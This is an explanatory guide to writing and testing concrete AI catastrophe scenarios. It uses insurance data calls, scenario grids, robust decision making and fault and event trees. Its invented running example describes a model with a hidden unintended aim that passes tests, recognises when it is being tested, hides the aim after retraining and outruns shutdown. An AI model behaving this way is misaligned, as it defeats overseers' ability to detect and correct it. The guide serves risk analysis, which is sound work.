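# How to build and test concrete scenarios of AI catastrophe

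## What makes a catastrophe scenario concrete and testable

A catastrophe scenario describes a sequence of possible future events, including the actors and causes, that ends in harm on a very large scale. Military planners, oil companies, nuclear engineers and insurers have written scenarios for decades, mostly to prepare for events with few or no precedents. Researchers now write them about artificial intelligence, where the feared outcomes range from attacks carried out with AI's help to AI systems that people can no longer control. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) adopts a definition of "catastrophic" that starts at around several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. No AI system has caused harm on that scale, so researchers have no past cases to work from.

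In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complained that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", meaning that they reason from general principles about intelligence and goals and leave out the mechanism. Chin repeated the phrase three months later and added that step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity are notably lacking. According to Dubber and Lazar, vague accounts show that catastrophe is conceivable but give no guidance on what to do, and a reader may well conclude that society can wait for clearer signs.

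The sentence "Advanced AI could escape human control and take over the world" has no date, so it can't be proved wrong by a year passing without a takeover. A regulator who believed it would still not know whether to inspect data centres, test models or draft emergency powers. Two people can also agree with it while imagining different events. One might picture a superintelligent system seizing power suddenly, and the other a slow process in which people hand over one institution after another to AI. Dubber and Lazar find both pictures in the literature, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

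A common reply to requests for a concrete scenario is that anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without naming a single move. This is a sound argument about the outcome if AI systems would outmatch people as the grandmaster outmatches the beginner, and a step-by-step scenario is one of the few ways to examine whether they would. The argument also doesn't help anyone decide which safeguard to pay for.

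### The terrorism insurance data call

American insurers get a much more exact kind of question every year. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 created a federal backstop for insurers' losses from terrorism and, as later amended, requires the Treasury to collect data from participating insurers. This "data call" includes a hypothetical attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reprints the 2024 version, which specifies a street corner in Atlanta, a time (eleven o'clock on a Tuesday morning) and a hazard. Insurers were to estimate their likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims, although no such attack had happened in Atlanta or anywhere else.

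Insurers usually price a risk from past claims, but terrorism has produced too few large losses for that, as the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains. The Treasury has therefore included questions of this kind in every data call from 2017 to 2026, with a new scenario each year, according to the notice for its *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). All but small insurers must answer, along with certain foreign insurers and "captives", which companies set up to insure themselves.

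The answers are specific enough to use, and an insurer could not have worked them out from the words "a major terrorist attack". For the 2025 scenario, set in Newark, the three groups' projected insured losses total about $1.5 billion. For the 2026 scenario, an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, they total about $14.6 billion, including nearly $13 billion in cyber losses. The U.S. Treasury also learned that two of the three groups would need federal money in the Newark scenario, and all three in the Ashburn scenario.

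The details affect the calculation. The street corner determines which insured buildings the hazard reaches, and the hour affects how many employees are inside them. A detail that changes nobody's answer is unnecessary, though it isn't always obvious in advance which details those are. Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing scenario writers with insurers, with the data call as a model for AI, but they leave open how much detail is enough to estimate severity and frequency.

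The Treasury's scenario is only a partial model for AI scenarios because it begins at the moment of the attack. It leaves out who planned the attack and who might have stopped it, and the Treasury doesn't ask insurers how likely it is. Insurers don't need that information to add up their exposure, but much of the disagreement about AI is over the earlier events and whether they lead to harm at all.

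### Scenarios, forecasts and related terms

An invented example, the automated-research scenario, helps clarify the terms. By a stated date, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do more than half of the research at a leading developer. One of the developer's models acquires a goal nobody intended. Testing does not find the goal, and it passes to successor models. The developer continues despite warning signs, and the systems cause harm above a stated size.

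| Term | Meaning | In the example (details invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | A described sequence of possible future events, with actors, causes and an outcome | The whole story, from automation to harm |
| Forecast | A statement of how likely a defined event is by a defined date | "There is a 40% chance that agents do more than half of this developer's research by the end of 2028" |
| Threat model | An account of how a particular source of danger could lead to a particular harm | A model with an unintended aim shapes its successors until people cannot correct them |
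| Wargame | An exercise in which people play decision-makers in a scenario and their choices affect what happens or is recommended | Players act as the developer's managers and a regulator when the warning signs appear |
| Signpost | An observable event or measurement that makes one scenario more or less likely than its rivals | Testers find the same unexplained behaviour in a model and in its successor |
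| Trigger | A threshold on a signpost at which a named party must take or review a stated action | After two such findings, the head of safety must review whether training continues |

Readers easily mistake a scenario for a forecast, which is a serious error because a detailed scenario is nearly always improbable. If each of the six steps in the example had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Scenario planners mostly ask instead whether a story is plausible, meaning that it fits what is known well enough to deserve analysis. Kees van der Heijden, one of the field's main writers, wrote that scenarios come from "causal rather than probabilistic thinking". *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) quotes this line in a study of how planners use the word. Spaniol and Rowland extracted 405 statements of what a scenario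 is, kept 77 as proper definitions and counted the words. They found broad agreement, despite the field's reputation for confusion about the term, that a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, shaped by forces outside the planner's control, and one of a set of differing stories.

The term "threat model" is less settled. Chin avoids it because it implies a threat actor, someone who means to do harm, and some AI risks have none. In the automated-research scenario, for example, nobody at the developer wants the outcome. The wider meaning in the table covers that scenario. A threat model is also more general than a scenario, because the same danger can lead to the same harm by several routes, and each route is a separate scenario.

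Unlike a signpost, which anyone can watch, a trigger exists only once a particular person or body has accepted a duty to respond.

### The parts of a well-formed scenario

Engineers who analyse risk use a stricter definition than planners do. For Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a risk scenario is a logically ordered chain of events that leads from a single hazard to a concrete harm. They ask its author for five things:

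- **The initiating hazard**, or source of danger. In the example this is the model with the unintended aim.
- **The preconditions.** Agents already do most of the research, so one model's work can shape the next.
- **The intermediate events in causal order**, covering both what people do and what state the technical systems are in.
- **The barriers**, which are safeguards that could stop the chain, and where each might hold or fail. The example has two: the developer's testing and its power to stop.
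- **The final harm**, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

In a causal chain, each step has to explain why the next one happens. Carpenter and colleagues split the Atlanta scenario into five elements and noted that these do not form a proper sequence, because place, time and hazard all describe a single moment. A step such as "the aim passes to successor models" follows from the earlier steps only if the first model has some influence over how the developer trains the later ones, and the scenario's author has to say what that influence is.

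A scenario should also explain why each safeguard fails, because if safeguards can fail for no stated reason, the story can end in any disaster. Carpenter and colleagues formally define a "counterfactual" narrative as one in which the catastrophe depends on an earlier action by a person or a machine, and a different action at that point would have averted it. Scenarios need this structure so that readers can see what could be done differently to prevent the catastrophe.

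A testable scenario also needs deadlines and measurable thresholds for at least some of its steps. The list doesn't include dates, so a scenario could have all five parts and still never be contradicted, no matter how much time passed.

Current practice falls well short of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Touzet and colleagues find that public scenarios tend to stay within one field, such as cyber risk, and usually leave out part of the chain. They also point out that most public risk estimates measure what a model can do. Capability is an input to a risk estimate, but a decision-maker can learn little from it about how much harm to expect or how likely that harm is.

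### Testing a story about something that has not happened

Researchers can test some steps of a scenario today, even though they can't stage the whole catastrophe. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, asked teams playing hostile groups to plan a biological attack, and found that using a language model made little appreciable difference. This result bears directly on one step in many misuse scenarios, but it will date quickly because it concerns the models and teams of 2024. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same people would later have found something worse. For the automated-research scenario, a developer could plant an aim in a model to stand in for an unintended one, then see whether testers who don't know about it can find it. If testers repeatedly succeeded, the scenario's third step would look less likely, although a planted aim may be easier to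 find than one that arises by accident.

We can test other steps by waiting. The claim that agents will do more than half of a developer's research by a stated date can be checked before any harm occurs, as can the dated predictions in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. This only works if the author sets resolution criteria in advance, which are the rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. Half of the research could mean half of the working hours, experiments or code, and agents might reach those three thresholds years apart. A prediction that comes true may also be weak evidence that the scenario will end in catastrophe. Someone who expects automated research to go well would also predict that agents will do more than half of it, so seeing this happen doesn't help us tell which outcome is more likely.

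For steps that no one can measure yet, an author can show the chain of events to experts in the relevant fields and ask them to find a step that would fail. A security engineer might say that the model could not reach the systems it needs, or point to a barrier the author forgot. A specific objection is valuable even when it is wrong, because the author has to answer it. A lack of objections is weaker evidence, since it depends on which experts were asked and how hard they tried. An objection that something has never happened does not show which step would fail. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

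Failing one of these tests may rule out a scenario as written, but it often doesn't rule out the threat model behind it. Suppose an analyst sees three mutually exclusive routes to the same harm and gives them chances of 3%, 2% and 1%. An experiment that rules out the first route roughly halves the total, from 6% to about 3%. Some failures matter even less. If agents are doing 40% of the research at the deadline instead of 50%, the later steps may only be delayed. An experiment can also fail to show an effect because it was done badly.

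A determined author can use this reasoning to defend any scenario against contrary evidence. One protection is to state beforehand which findings would refute the scenario. The automated-research scenario could survive a missed date for its first step, but not strong evidence that testing reliably finds unintended aims in both the first model and its successors, because the rest of the chain depends on the aim going unnoticed. If an author cannot name any finding that would refute the scenario, it is no more testable than the vague sentence, despite its added detail.

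### Where the methods come from

The planners' kind of scenario began in American defence research after the Second World War. Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and escalate. According to the histories that Spaniol and Rowland draw on, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios, a term from film, and Kahn liked the word because it emphasised inventing a story more than forecasting. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell brought the method into business and had managers think through a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973. Planners who use their approach, called Intuitive Logics, rely on group discussion and judge a scenario by its plausibility.

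Engineers in nuclear power and aviation started using scenarios to understand accidents. They drew fault and event trees to find out which combinations of failures could destroy a reactor or an aircraft. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as having three components: a scenario of what can happen, its likelihood and its consequences. By that definition, a scenario without a probability is incomplete. Many planners in Wack's tradition would deliberately leave the probability out, because they feared managers would look only at the most likely scenario. Touzet and colleagues agree with the engineers. They argue that scenarios need estimates to support real decisions about trade-offs, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk.

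## Choosing which scenarios to write, and how many

A planning team can write perhaps ten AI scenarios in useful detail, so it should choose them based on the decision they have to inform. A government deciding whether to license large training runs needs some scenarios in which licensing would prevent harm and others in which it would mostly waste money. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs different scenarios, and it can ignore most questions about which company builds the most capable model.

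A narrow decision may need very few scenarios. Anthropic explained its choice of safety research using an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic scenario, which differ only in how hard it will be to make AI systems safe. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wants AI governance researchers to take up scenario planning, cites this as an example of planning with a single "strategic parameter", its term for a feature of the world that affects which policies would work. The group argues for scenario planning mainly on the grounds that AI forecasting has a weak record. In a large survey, experts' answers shifted with the wording of the question, and in a forecasting tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction after months of debate. Convergence Analysis wants planners to compare strategies across several scenarios, and then ask forecasters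 about the conditions that determine whether a strategy works.

It also recommends writing "theories of victory", which describe how humanity might avoid an existential catastrophe, and notes that researchers have written far fewer of these than threat models. A good one has to work over the long term, because a strategy that holds the risk at 1% a year still leaves about a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. Anyone writing catastrophe scenarios needs some futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe for comparison, because a policy that prevents disaster in one future might be unnecessary or harmful in another.

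Scenarios can start from a decision without letting the decision-makers choose the futures. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of emerging commercial and foreign space programmes. In one, the centre would mainly connect NASA with those programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which preserved their usual assumptions. SpaceX began flying NASA astronauts in 2020. The discussions eventually led to new partnerships, but the leaders had rejected the scenario they most needed to consider.

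Companies can also produce scenarios with no decision in mind. Chermack and colleagues describe an analysis of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Most of the reports gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed strategy.

### The two-by-two grid

Intuitive Logics, the approach that Wack's team made famous at Shell, remains the standard method. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) divides it into eight stages. Suppose a European government is using it to decide what powers an AI regulator should have by 2031.

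1. The planners agree on the focal issue and the time horizon. Here these are the regulator's powers and the next five years.
2. They list the driving forces that could affect the issue, such as the supply of chips and training data, investment, theft of AI models, and rivalry between the United States and China.
3. They group related forces into clusters and draw each cluster as a diagram of causes and effects leading to one outcome. Chips, data and the automation of research might all lead to "how fast AI improves". The diagram doesn't yet assume a direction.
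4. For each cluster, they describe the two most extreme outcomes they still find plausible. AI might stop improving much, or AI agents might take over research and speed it up several times.
5. They rank the clusters by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it would affect the focal issue, then keep the top two.
6. They cross these two outcomes to make a grid with four quadrants.
7. They add short descriptions to each quadrant. With fast progress and a single leading developer, for example, the regulator might have only one company to inspect but little time to do it.
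8. They expand each description into a story that explains how the world got there.

The wording at the fourth stage matters a lot. In an experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues got more extreme answers when they asked for "surprising" outcomes than when they asked for "plausible" ones.

CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) includes the axes of such a grid for AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote its five scenarios for policymakers. One axis is the speed of progress. Either automated research leads to rapid progress towards fully autonomous agents, or progress levels off and developers turn to narrower systems. The other axis is concentration, meaning whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

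| Scenario | Main story | The two endings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | Larger training runs bring smaller and smaller gains, and AI settles into narrow uses | Cheap, widely available tools improve daily life, or hackers strip the safeguards from an open model and cybercrime surges |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents and gain control of the market | Digital workers drive growth at the expense of human ones, or governments can no longer challenge the companies |
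| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Progress continues under tight control, or competition pushes developers to scale up again |
| Arms Race | The United States and China back rival national projects | War breaks out, or the two sides settle into a long standoff |
| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | AI systems try to consolidate power, or developers in many countries share the frontier |

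The automated-research scenario, with its first ending, belongs under Take-off. So does a world where research is just as automated but testers find the unintended aim in time. The grid can't distinguish these worlds because speed and concentration are the same in both, even though only one ends in catastrophe. A developer deciding how much to spend on testing would need a different axis, such as how reliably tests find hidden aims.

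Planners can also pick two axes that are closely correlated. If automated research gives the leading developer a growing advantage, for example, fast progress will rarely occur alongside many equal competitors. Few plausible scenarios would then fit that quadrant of the grid, and a team writing one would struggle to explain how it came about.

These are reasons to use the grid with care, but its advantage is that busy people understand it. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) compares ways of handling uncertainty in energy planning, and notes that small sets of narratives are easy to explain to policymakers but explore very little of the uncertainty. For AI, the grid suits a short workshop with officials discussing a broad question, when two uncertainties clearly matter more than the rest. It is a poor way to find routes to catastrophe, because these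 may depend on four or five conditions occurring together.

### Listing many dimensions and pruning the combinations

CFG built its five scenarios using morphological analysis rather than a grid, so they don't fit neatly into four quadrants. In morphological analysis, planners list many dimensions, give each a few possible values and consider every combination. There can be too many combinations to review individually. Ten dimensions with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, and spending one minute on each would take more than 18 years without breaks.

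When there are too many combinations to study, one option is to assess each dimension separately. According to Convergence Analysis, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield did roughly this when they studied whether European competition law would still work as AI developed. They had 486 combinations and assessed the law against nearly every dimension on its own. This approach ignores interactions between dimensions. For example, someone might generally prefer advanced AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, but prefer the earlier date if AI is easy to make safe, because people would get the benefits sooner.

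Planners can account for interactions between dimensions and still avoid most of the work by checking values in pairs. Ten dimensions with five values each make 45 pairs of dimensions, each with 25 pairs of values. A team could check all 1,125 pairs of values in a few days. Each pair it rules out removes 390,625 combinations, or one in twenty-five.

CFG started with 25 parameters that could affect high-stakes policy choices, and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped "job loss", for instance, because that depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Each of the nine was a yes-or-no question with a definition, such as whether agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG then discarded pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and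 it gives four examples:

- Research isn't automated, and nobody has solved alignment for highly capable systems. CFG considered misalignment a smaller concern if AI doesn't become that capable.
- The United States and China are in an arms race, but research isn't automated. CFG thought AI would probably not become a national security priority in that case.
- One developer leads all others by at least a year, America's lead over China is narrow, and there is no international agreement.
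- Powerful open models exist, and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

Together, these four rules reduce the 512 combinations to 210. CFG may have applied other rules that it doesn't list, but it got down to about ten mostly by grouping similar stories and asking which mattered to policymakers.

The rules are also open to argument. An arms race over AI without automated research doesn't seem far-fetched, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, which don't improve themselves. The third combination is impossible if the leading developer is American, but not if it is Chinese. CFG dropped the fourth because misuse matters more for policy, and says that harmless open models are not unlikely, so the ten endings don't cover everything it considers possible. Publishing the rules, as CFG did, at least lets people find such problems.

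CFG then showed drafts to 20 experts, none of whom worked directly for AI companies. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but added the long standoff scenario after experts argued that states might act more cautiously.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, prunes in a way better suited to misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe scenarios by who attacks, what they attack and how. For cyberattacks they use five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, along with published lists of infrastructure sectors and attack types. This gives 560 combinations. They cut these down in three ways:

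- History. They favour attacks that have been common, but deliberately add a few new elements for variety.
- Plausibility. Hobbyists don't usually attack well-guarded defence targets, so that combination goes.
- The expected effect of AI. They keep scenarios where AI would make attackers more skilled, let them attack far more often, or make a new kind of attack possible.

The remaining scenarios are the start of a six-step method for estimating risk. Because the results are meant to help decide whether to release a model, Murray and colleagues want the scenarios to represent a large share of the possible harm. CFG instead aimed to show policymakers contrasting worlds.

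Filtering scenarios by whether they have happened before is reasonable for cybercrime, which happens every day, but it would remove every loss-of-control scenario, since none has happened. Categories such as attacker and target also fit badly, because the automated-research scenario has no attacker at the start and its "target" could be almost anything. An analyst could instead categorize scenarios by the source of the unintended aim, the access the system has and the safeguard that fails, then remove combinations that are technically inconsistent. For AI, this works best when experts can say with some confidence that two conditions don't go together. When they are guessing, the method will still produce a tidy list, which makes the guesses harder to see.

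Researchers can also survey experts and use their guesses to choose scenarios. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kyle Kilian and colleagues that began with 14 dimensions and 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers asked experts to forecast each dimension, then used a computer to find the four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts.

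### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict the war with their combat simulations. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight could come from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. RAND researchers later developed an answer called robust decision making. Analysts run an imperfect model thousands of times under different assumptions and look for plans that do reasonably well in most of the runs.

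RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. Decision-makers and analysts first agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties. A computer then simulates each option in many plausible futures. The analysts look for clusters of futures in which an option fails. The decision-makers use these clusters to improve the option or to weigh whether it is worth adopting anyway. They repeat the cycle until they settle on a strategy.

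An early application compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, both, and neither. The researchers ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs in 1,611 futures. All of these futures reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination of tax and subsidy was the most robust policy.

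Researchers often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would. If *u*(*i*, *j*) is the value of policy *i* in future *j*, the policy's regret is the highest value any available policy achieves in that future, minus *u*(*i*, *j*). Here is an invented example, with scores out of ten.

| Policy | Progress levels off | Fast progress, one leader | Fast progress, many developers | Largest regret |
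| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave developers alone | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| License all large training runs now | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Require reports now, and license once agents automate research | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The third policy isn't the best in any of the three futures, so nobody planning for only one of them would choose it. But it is never far behind the best, so a planner who wants to avoid large mistakes would pick it. Probabilities still matter, because with these scores, licensing now has a higher expected value than the third policy if the chance that progress levels off is below 25%. Someone confident of fast progress would therefore give up some expected value by choosing the third policy for its robustness.

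Scenario discovery draws its scenarios from simulation results. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines the aim as finding combinations of inputs strongly associated with a policy's failure. Such a combination is called a "box" because it sets limits on a few inputs and leaves the others free. A common algorithm starts with all the simulated futures and repeatedly trims away a thin slice that contains few failures.

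Suppose a licensing plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 simulated futures. The algorithm might find a box in which automation speeds up research more than threefold and at least five developers share the frontier. If the plan fails in 1,500 of the box's 1,800 futures, the box contains 75% of all the failures and has a failure rate of 83%. A smaller box might have a higher failure rate but miss more of the failures. The analysts choose a compromise before anyone writes the story of how the world could end up in that box.

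In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied robust decision making to AI. He used an economic model to test 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures, which differed in factors such as how fast automation spreads and how much it raises productivity. The model separates automation that replaces human labour from automation that improves processes machines already carry out. Every top-performing package, whatever the objective, included strong incentives for improving already automated processes. Whether to encourage replacing human labour as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without incentives.

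This is a sensible use of the method, since economists already have models of growth and automation. However, Sytsma measured success by income and inequality, so a package would not have scored worse for making a catastrophe more likely. More generally, a search can only find failures that the model can produce, and no one has a trusted model of how an AI system acquires an unintended aim and passes it to its successors. A team could still build a crude model of the six steps in the automated-research scenario and vary every probability widely. This might show, for instance, that a plan relying on testing fails whenever tests miss more than a certain share of hidden aims. But people would have to think of the routes to catastrophe first, because the search wouldn't find new ones.

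### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Companies have used scenario planning since the 1970s, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect. The most realistic test comes from transport planning. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops at three American agencies, where executives, officials and other experts assessed real transport investments over a thirty-year horizon. At the first two, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered before reading any scenario, after working through one, and after seeing how the investments fared in all three or four scenarios.

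Experts often revised their judgements between the first questionnaire and the last. In the first workshop, 189 of 343 paired judgements (55.1%) changed. In the second, 69.5% did, though that workshop used a finer confidence scale that would have picked up smaller changes. Average confidence in the second workshop barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814.

The results after a single scenario matter most for AI. When experts in the second workshop changed their judgement of an investment, 62.9% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, compared with 47.2% for all investments. If it was wasteful in their scenario, 68.6% of the changes were against it, compared with 52.8% overall. Experts who started out completely certain were about half as likely as the others to change their judgements.

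Phadnis and colleagues couldn't have a control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's input. A day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have changed just as many judgements without any scenarios. The effect of the single scenario is harder to explain by discussion alone, since the researchers had randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation. But that finding is partly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful or wasteful in their scenario.

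The third workshop tested whether seeing several scenarios makes people prefer flexible plans. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The 351 pairs of recommendations came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than pairs from 351 different people would be.

Earlier experiments on confidence had produced conflicting results. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of quantities such as world population decades ahead. Phadnis and colleagues point out that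 only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and that Schoemaker's students were more familiar with their task. The two experiments also measured different things. Reading several scenarios could convince someone that a wide range of outcomes is possible, and also make them surer of their best guess because they have thought about it longer.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports more encouraging results from an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning made the students less susceptible to framing, in which the wording of the options changes what people choose. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves.

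In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty, apparently mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This focus on worst cases is probably an improvement when a bad outcome is irreversible, but it could be a mistake when the worst case is extremely unlikely and expensive to prepare for.

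In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who had seen a second, opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts from the first one and were more confident in them. Asking for probabilities after presenting a utopia next to a catastrophe may therefore produce worse answers than asking beforehand.

Very little of this research concerns AI. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment with 42 people from an online community, about half of whom considered a crisis between the United States and China before estimating the chances of cooperation. Considering the crisis may have raised their estimates, but the group was too small and unusual to tell us much about how officials would react.

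Some scholars of scenario planning doubt that experiments suit the subject, partly because so much depends on the setting. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, 2022) defends them, provided researchers think carefully about what a replication should reproduce. But even good experiments measure judgements made within hours or days, so they don't show whether a company or government that uses scenarios does better over twenty years.

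### Publishing one AI scenario or several

AI 2027 follows one main story to two endings, while CFG published five stories with ten endings. The transport workshops suggest that readers who spend an hour absorbed in a single story may come to favour whatever policies work in it, even if they don't consider that future especially likely. In the invented example above, readers of a fast-progress story would want licensing immediately, and readers of a story like Plateau would want no new rules. Neither group would have much reason to consider the policy that does fairly well in both.

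Writing a single scenario has advantages, though. It leaves more time to work out the mechanism and the dates, which makes the scenario easier to test. One scenario is also enough for some purposes, such as when a developer wants to know whether its testers could find a hidden aim. And different groups can supply the alternatives, as long as readers see more than one scenario.

Several scenarios are better than one when somebody has to choose a policy. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations met in Washington in July 2026 to map two very different futures and work backwards to actions worth taking this year in either case. Having several scenarios also helps when one turns out to be wrong. In CFG's Plateau, progress in AI has largely stalled by late 2026, which hasn't happened, but planners can still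 use the other four scenarios.

There is no evidence for an ideal number of scenarios. A practical approach is to start with two futures that would lead a decision-maker to choose different policies, and to add a third only if it would change the choice again. CFG similarly merged variations that made no difference to the decision. The most useful scenario to pair with the automated-research one would be a world with the same amount of automation in which the tests work, because comparing the two would show how much the developer should be willing to pay for better tests.

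## Writing the chain of events from cause to harm

After choosing a scenario, a team has to work out how each event leads to the next. Chin first outlines a hazard, an event and a consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities in these fields, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He then expands the outline into a flowchart that shows where safeguards could go. In his biological example, some safeguards limit what the AI tool can do, and others make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

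An outline like this takes a few minutes to write and shows how much is missing. Chin's example of sudden loss of control starts with a superintelligent AI, which makes bioweapons and drones and drives humanity extinct. He took the story from a work of fiction and accepts that some readers will find it unrealistic. The outline doesn't explain how the AI would develop harmful aims or why nobody would stop it.

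### Working forwards and backwards

Engineers fill these gaps with two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches on whether each safeguard works. A fault tree runs backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that would produce it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 American study of reactor safety was the first to use both on a large scale.

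In a small event tree for the automated-research scenario, the initiating event occurs when a developer finishes training a research model that has an unintended aim.

| Do tests find the aim? | Does the developer keep it out of successors? | Does the developer stop when warning signs appear? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | – | – | The developer retrains the model |
| No | Yes | – | One flawed model, which the developer eventually retires |
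| No | No | Yes | An expensive pause |
| No | No | No | The systems can go on to cause serious harm |

Three yes-or-no questions could produce eight paths, but this tree has only four because each safeguard ends the scenario if it works. That assumption may not hold, since retraining might teach the model to hide the aim without removing it. The first "yes" would then need another branch.

The event tree doesn't explain why the tests would fail. For that, the author can draw a fault tree, using the method that Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook (NUREG-0492)*, set out for the American nuclear regulator. Suppose the developer checks its models in two ways. It would miss the aim only if both of these happened:

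- Behavioural tests miss it, because either (A) no test creates a situation in which the aim would change what the model does, or (B) the model recognises the tests and behaves well in them.
- Inspection of the model's internal workings misses it, because either (C) the tools cannot read the relevant part, or (D) staff skip the inspection to meet a deadline.

Engineers call "both" an AND gate and "either" an OR gate. They call the smallest combinations of causes that produce the failure its minimal cut sets. This tree has four: A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D. Each contains two causes, which protects the developer against any single mistake only if the causes are independent. Suppose the deadline that makes staff skip the inspection also makes them drop the behavioural tests that would have revealed the aim. The deadline is then enough by itself to produce the failure, and a third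 check that staff would also skip adds no protection.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines the two diagrams. According to its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, each heading in a reactor's event tree usually stands for a system that has to respond to the initiating event, and analysts draw a fault tree for each one. Likewise, the fault tree above explains the "no" under the first question in the event tree. The NRC also splits the work into three levels: damage to the reactor core, release of radioactivity from the plant, and harm to people and land. Analysts can therefore study how a core gets damaged without first estimating how many people would be hurt.

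A bow-tie diagram places both trees around one central event. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes are on the left, along with preventive safeguards such as limits on computing power. The consequences are on the right, along with safeguards that limit the damage, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. This layout makes it obvious when a plan has no safeguards to limit the damage.

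*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) rejects all three diagrams for analysing loss of control because they trace accidents to broken parts and assume a clear triggering event. It uses methods that look for dangerous interactions between parts that work as intended. For example, a safety team might correctly decide to shut down an agent, but its approval procedure might take so long that the agent does the damage first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes a similar approach to cases where AI is one component of a larger control system.

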